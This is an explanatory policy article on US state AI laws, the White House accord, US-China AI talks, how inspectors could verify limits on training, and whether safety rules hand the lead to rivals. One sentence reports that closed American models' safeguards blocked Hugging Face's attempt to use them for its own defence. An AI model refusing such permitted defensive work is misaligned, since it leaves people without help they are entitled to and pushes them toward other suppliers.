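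New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million and forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul had the text rewritten using California's law as a model.

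Huxiu reports that Illinois's law goes further by explicitly covering the development of a model as well as its release. The main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at release, and the laws influence training mainly through assessments of internal use and yearly external audits.

AI companies have split over these laws. Anthropic endorsed California's bill before it passed, while OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. Both companies welcomed New York's law after it was rewritten and asked for a national standard. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York bill.

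The federal government has tried to remove state AI rules without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

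The accord covers most of the leading American developers, which no state law was certain to do if the Justice Department won its cases. But it has no penalties, and in the models described earlier, voluntary pledges without penalties changed nothing. The state laws have narrower requirements, but they let a prosecutor take a company to court for ignoring its own safety framework.

Federal policy may change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Trump can still veto their bills until January 2029.

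### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

None of these laws binds a Chinese developer that stays out of Western markets. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first talks in New York in September. Roytburg writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. But on the day of his summit with Xi Jinping that week, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

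The two governments then published almost identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI". Both announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither limited what anyone could build.

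Even the incident channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The state laws are the closest thing the United States has to such a system, and the federal government has been trying to overturn them.

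Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but he gave more than one version of the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, people must take part in "any military decisions", and in another, AI may not act alone in "major military actions". The second would allow a drone to choose and attack a single tank by itself, and most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about attacks of this kind.

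The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of armed forces. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that a day later Washington had not yet published its own account of the talks. For now, the agreement on military decisions is therefore known only from Bessent's description. President Biden and Xi made a similar agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can check that the other has kept it.

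Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

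### What would inspectors have to check?

A limit on training would be much harder to keep than a promise to report incidents, because a country that secretly exceeded it might take the lead. Each side would need to know where the other's advanced chips are, what the chips in known data centres are computing, and whether anyone is training a model in a hidden one.

Governments can already find the largest sites by satellite. Inspectors could use TSMC's production records to count most of the advanced chips, but smugglers and resellers have made the chips hard to trace after they are sold.

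The size of a hidden site depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2023, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, and an intelligence agency would have a good chance of noticing that. But if efficiency improves at the threefold yearly rate used earlier, then three years later about 1,100 of the same chips could train an equivalent model in 100 days. They would draw 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply.

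Inspectors need access to a known data centre to check what it is computing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and check whether it produced the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, repeating 60 intervals chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>) of including a falsified one and exposing it. The method works only on declared chips, and a developer would have to let inspectors use its code and data without giving them a chance to steal either.

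Inspectors could get some evidence of whether chips are training a model, without seeing the code, by measuring the traffic between them. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires far less exchange. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which produces traffic much like that from answering users. A treaty that limited only pretraining would be easier to verify but would miss a growing part of training.

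The EU is ahead on access because its AI Act already lets officials examine a model. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, politicians and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computation a developer used. The United States and China have not agreed to any inspections. Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September that governments start with a commitment every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify one another's commitments. States would probably sign such a ban readily, but the Soviet Union also signed the convention on biological weapons and secretly violated it.

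### Do strict rules hand the lead to rivals?

Opponents of unilateral rules argue that a country that restrains its own developers will be overtaken by one that does not. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese developers are close enough behind to make being overtaken a serious worry, and no American law can recall an open-weight model published in China. Safety rules can also drive users to foreign suppliers. Roytburg recounts that when Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself in July, the models' safeguards blocked the attempt, so the company used an open model from China.

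How much a rule shortens a lead depends on what the rule requires. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law makes them spend two weeks on tests before each release. Their lead in released products falls to five and a half months and stays there, because they can work on the next model during the tests. A law that made all their research 10 percent slower would shorten the lead by about three days every month, and rivals who kept up their pace would catch up after five years. A complete halt would erase the lead in six months. Rivals who learn from the leaders' models would slow down too, so these figures overstate the loss.

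Most of the rules now in force burden developers even less than the two-week test. Publishing a safety framework, protecting employees who report dangers and telling the authorities about a break-in barely slow a developer down, and the largest companies already do much of this. A company that cites China as a reason to be spared such duties is using a good argument against a long halt to avoid a small burden. Sam Altman weakened that argument when he told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again.

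The American government has also sometimes been willing to trade away part of its lead. It allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, though Bessent said that China has ordered few of them. Other countries suspect that the safety argument can also serve the interests of the country in the lead. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny technology to others.

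The worry about rivals is justified for a real limit on training, but a law can allow for it. Congress could, for example, limit the largest training runs and suspend the limit if Chinese models came within three months of the American frontier. Officials could measure the gap fairly well by testing the models that Chinese companies release, though they couldn't test unreleased ones.
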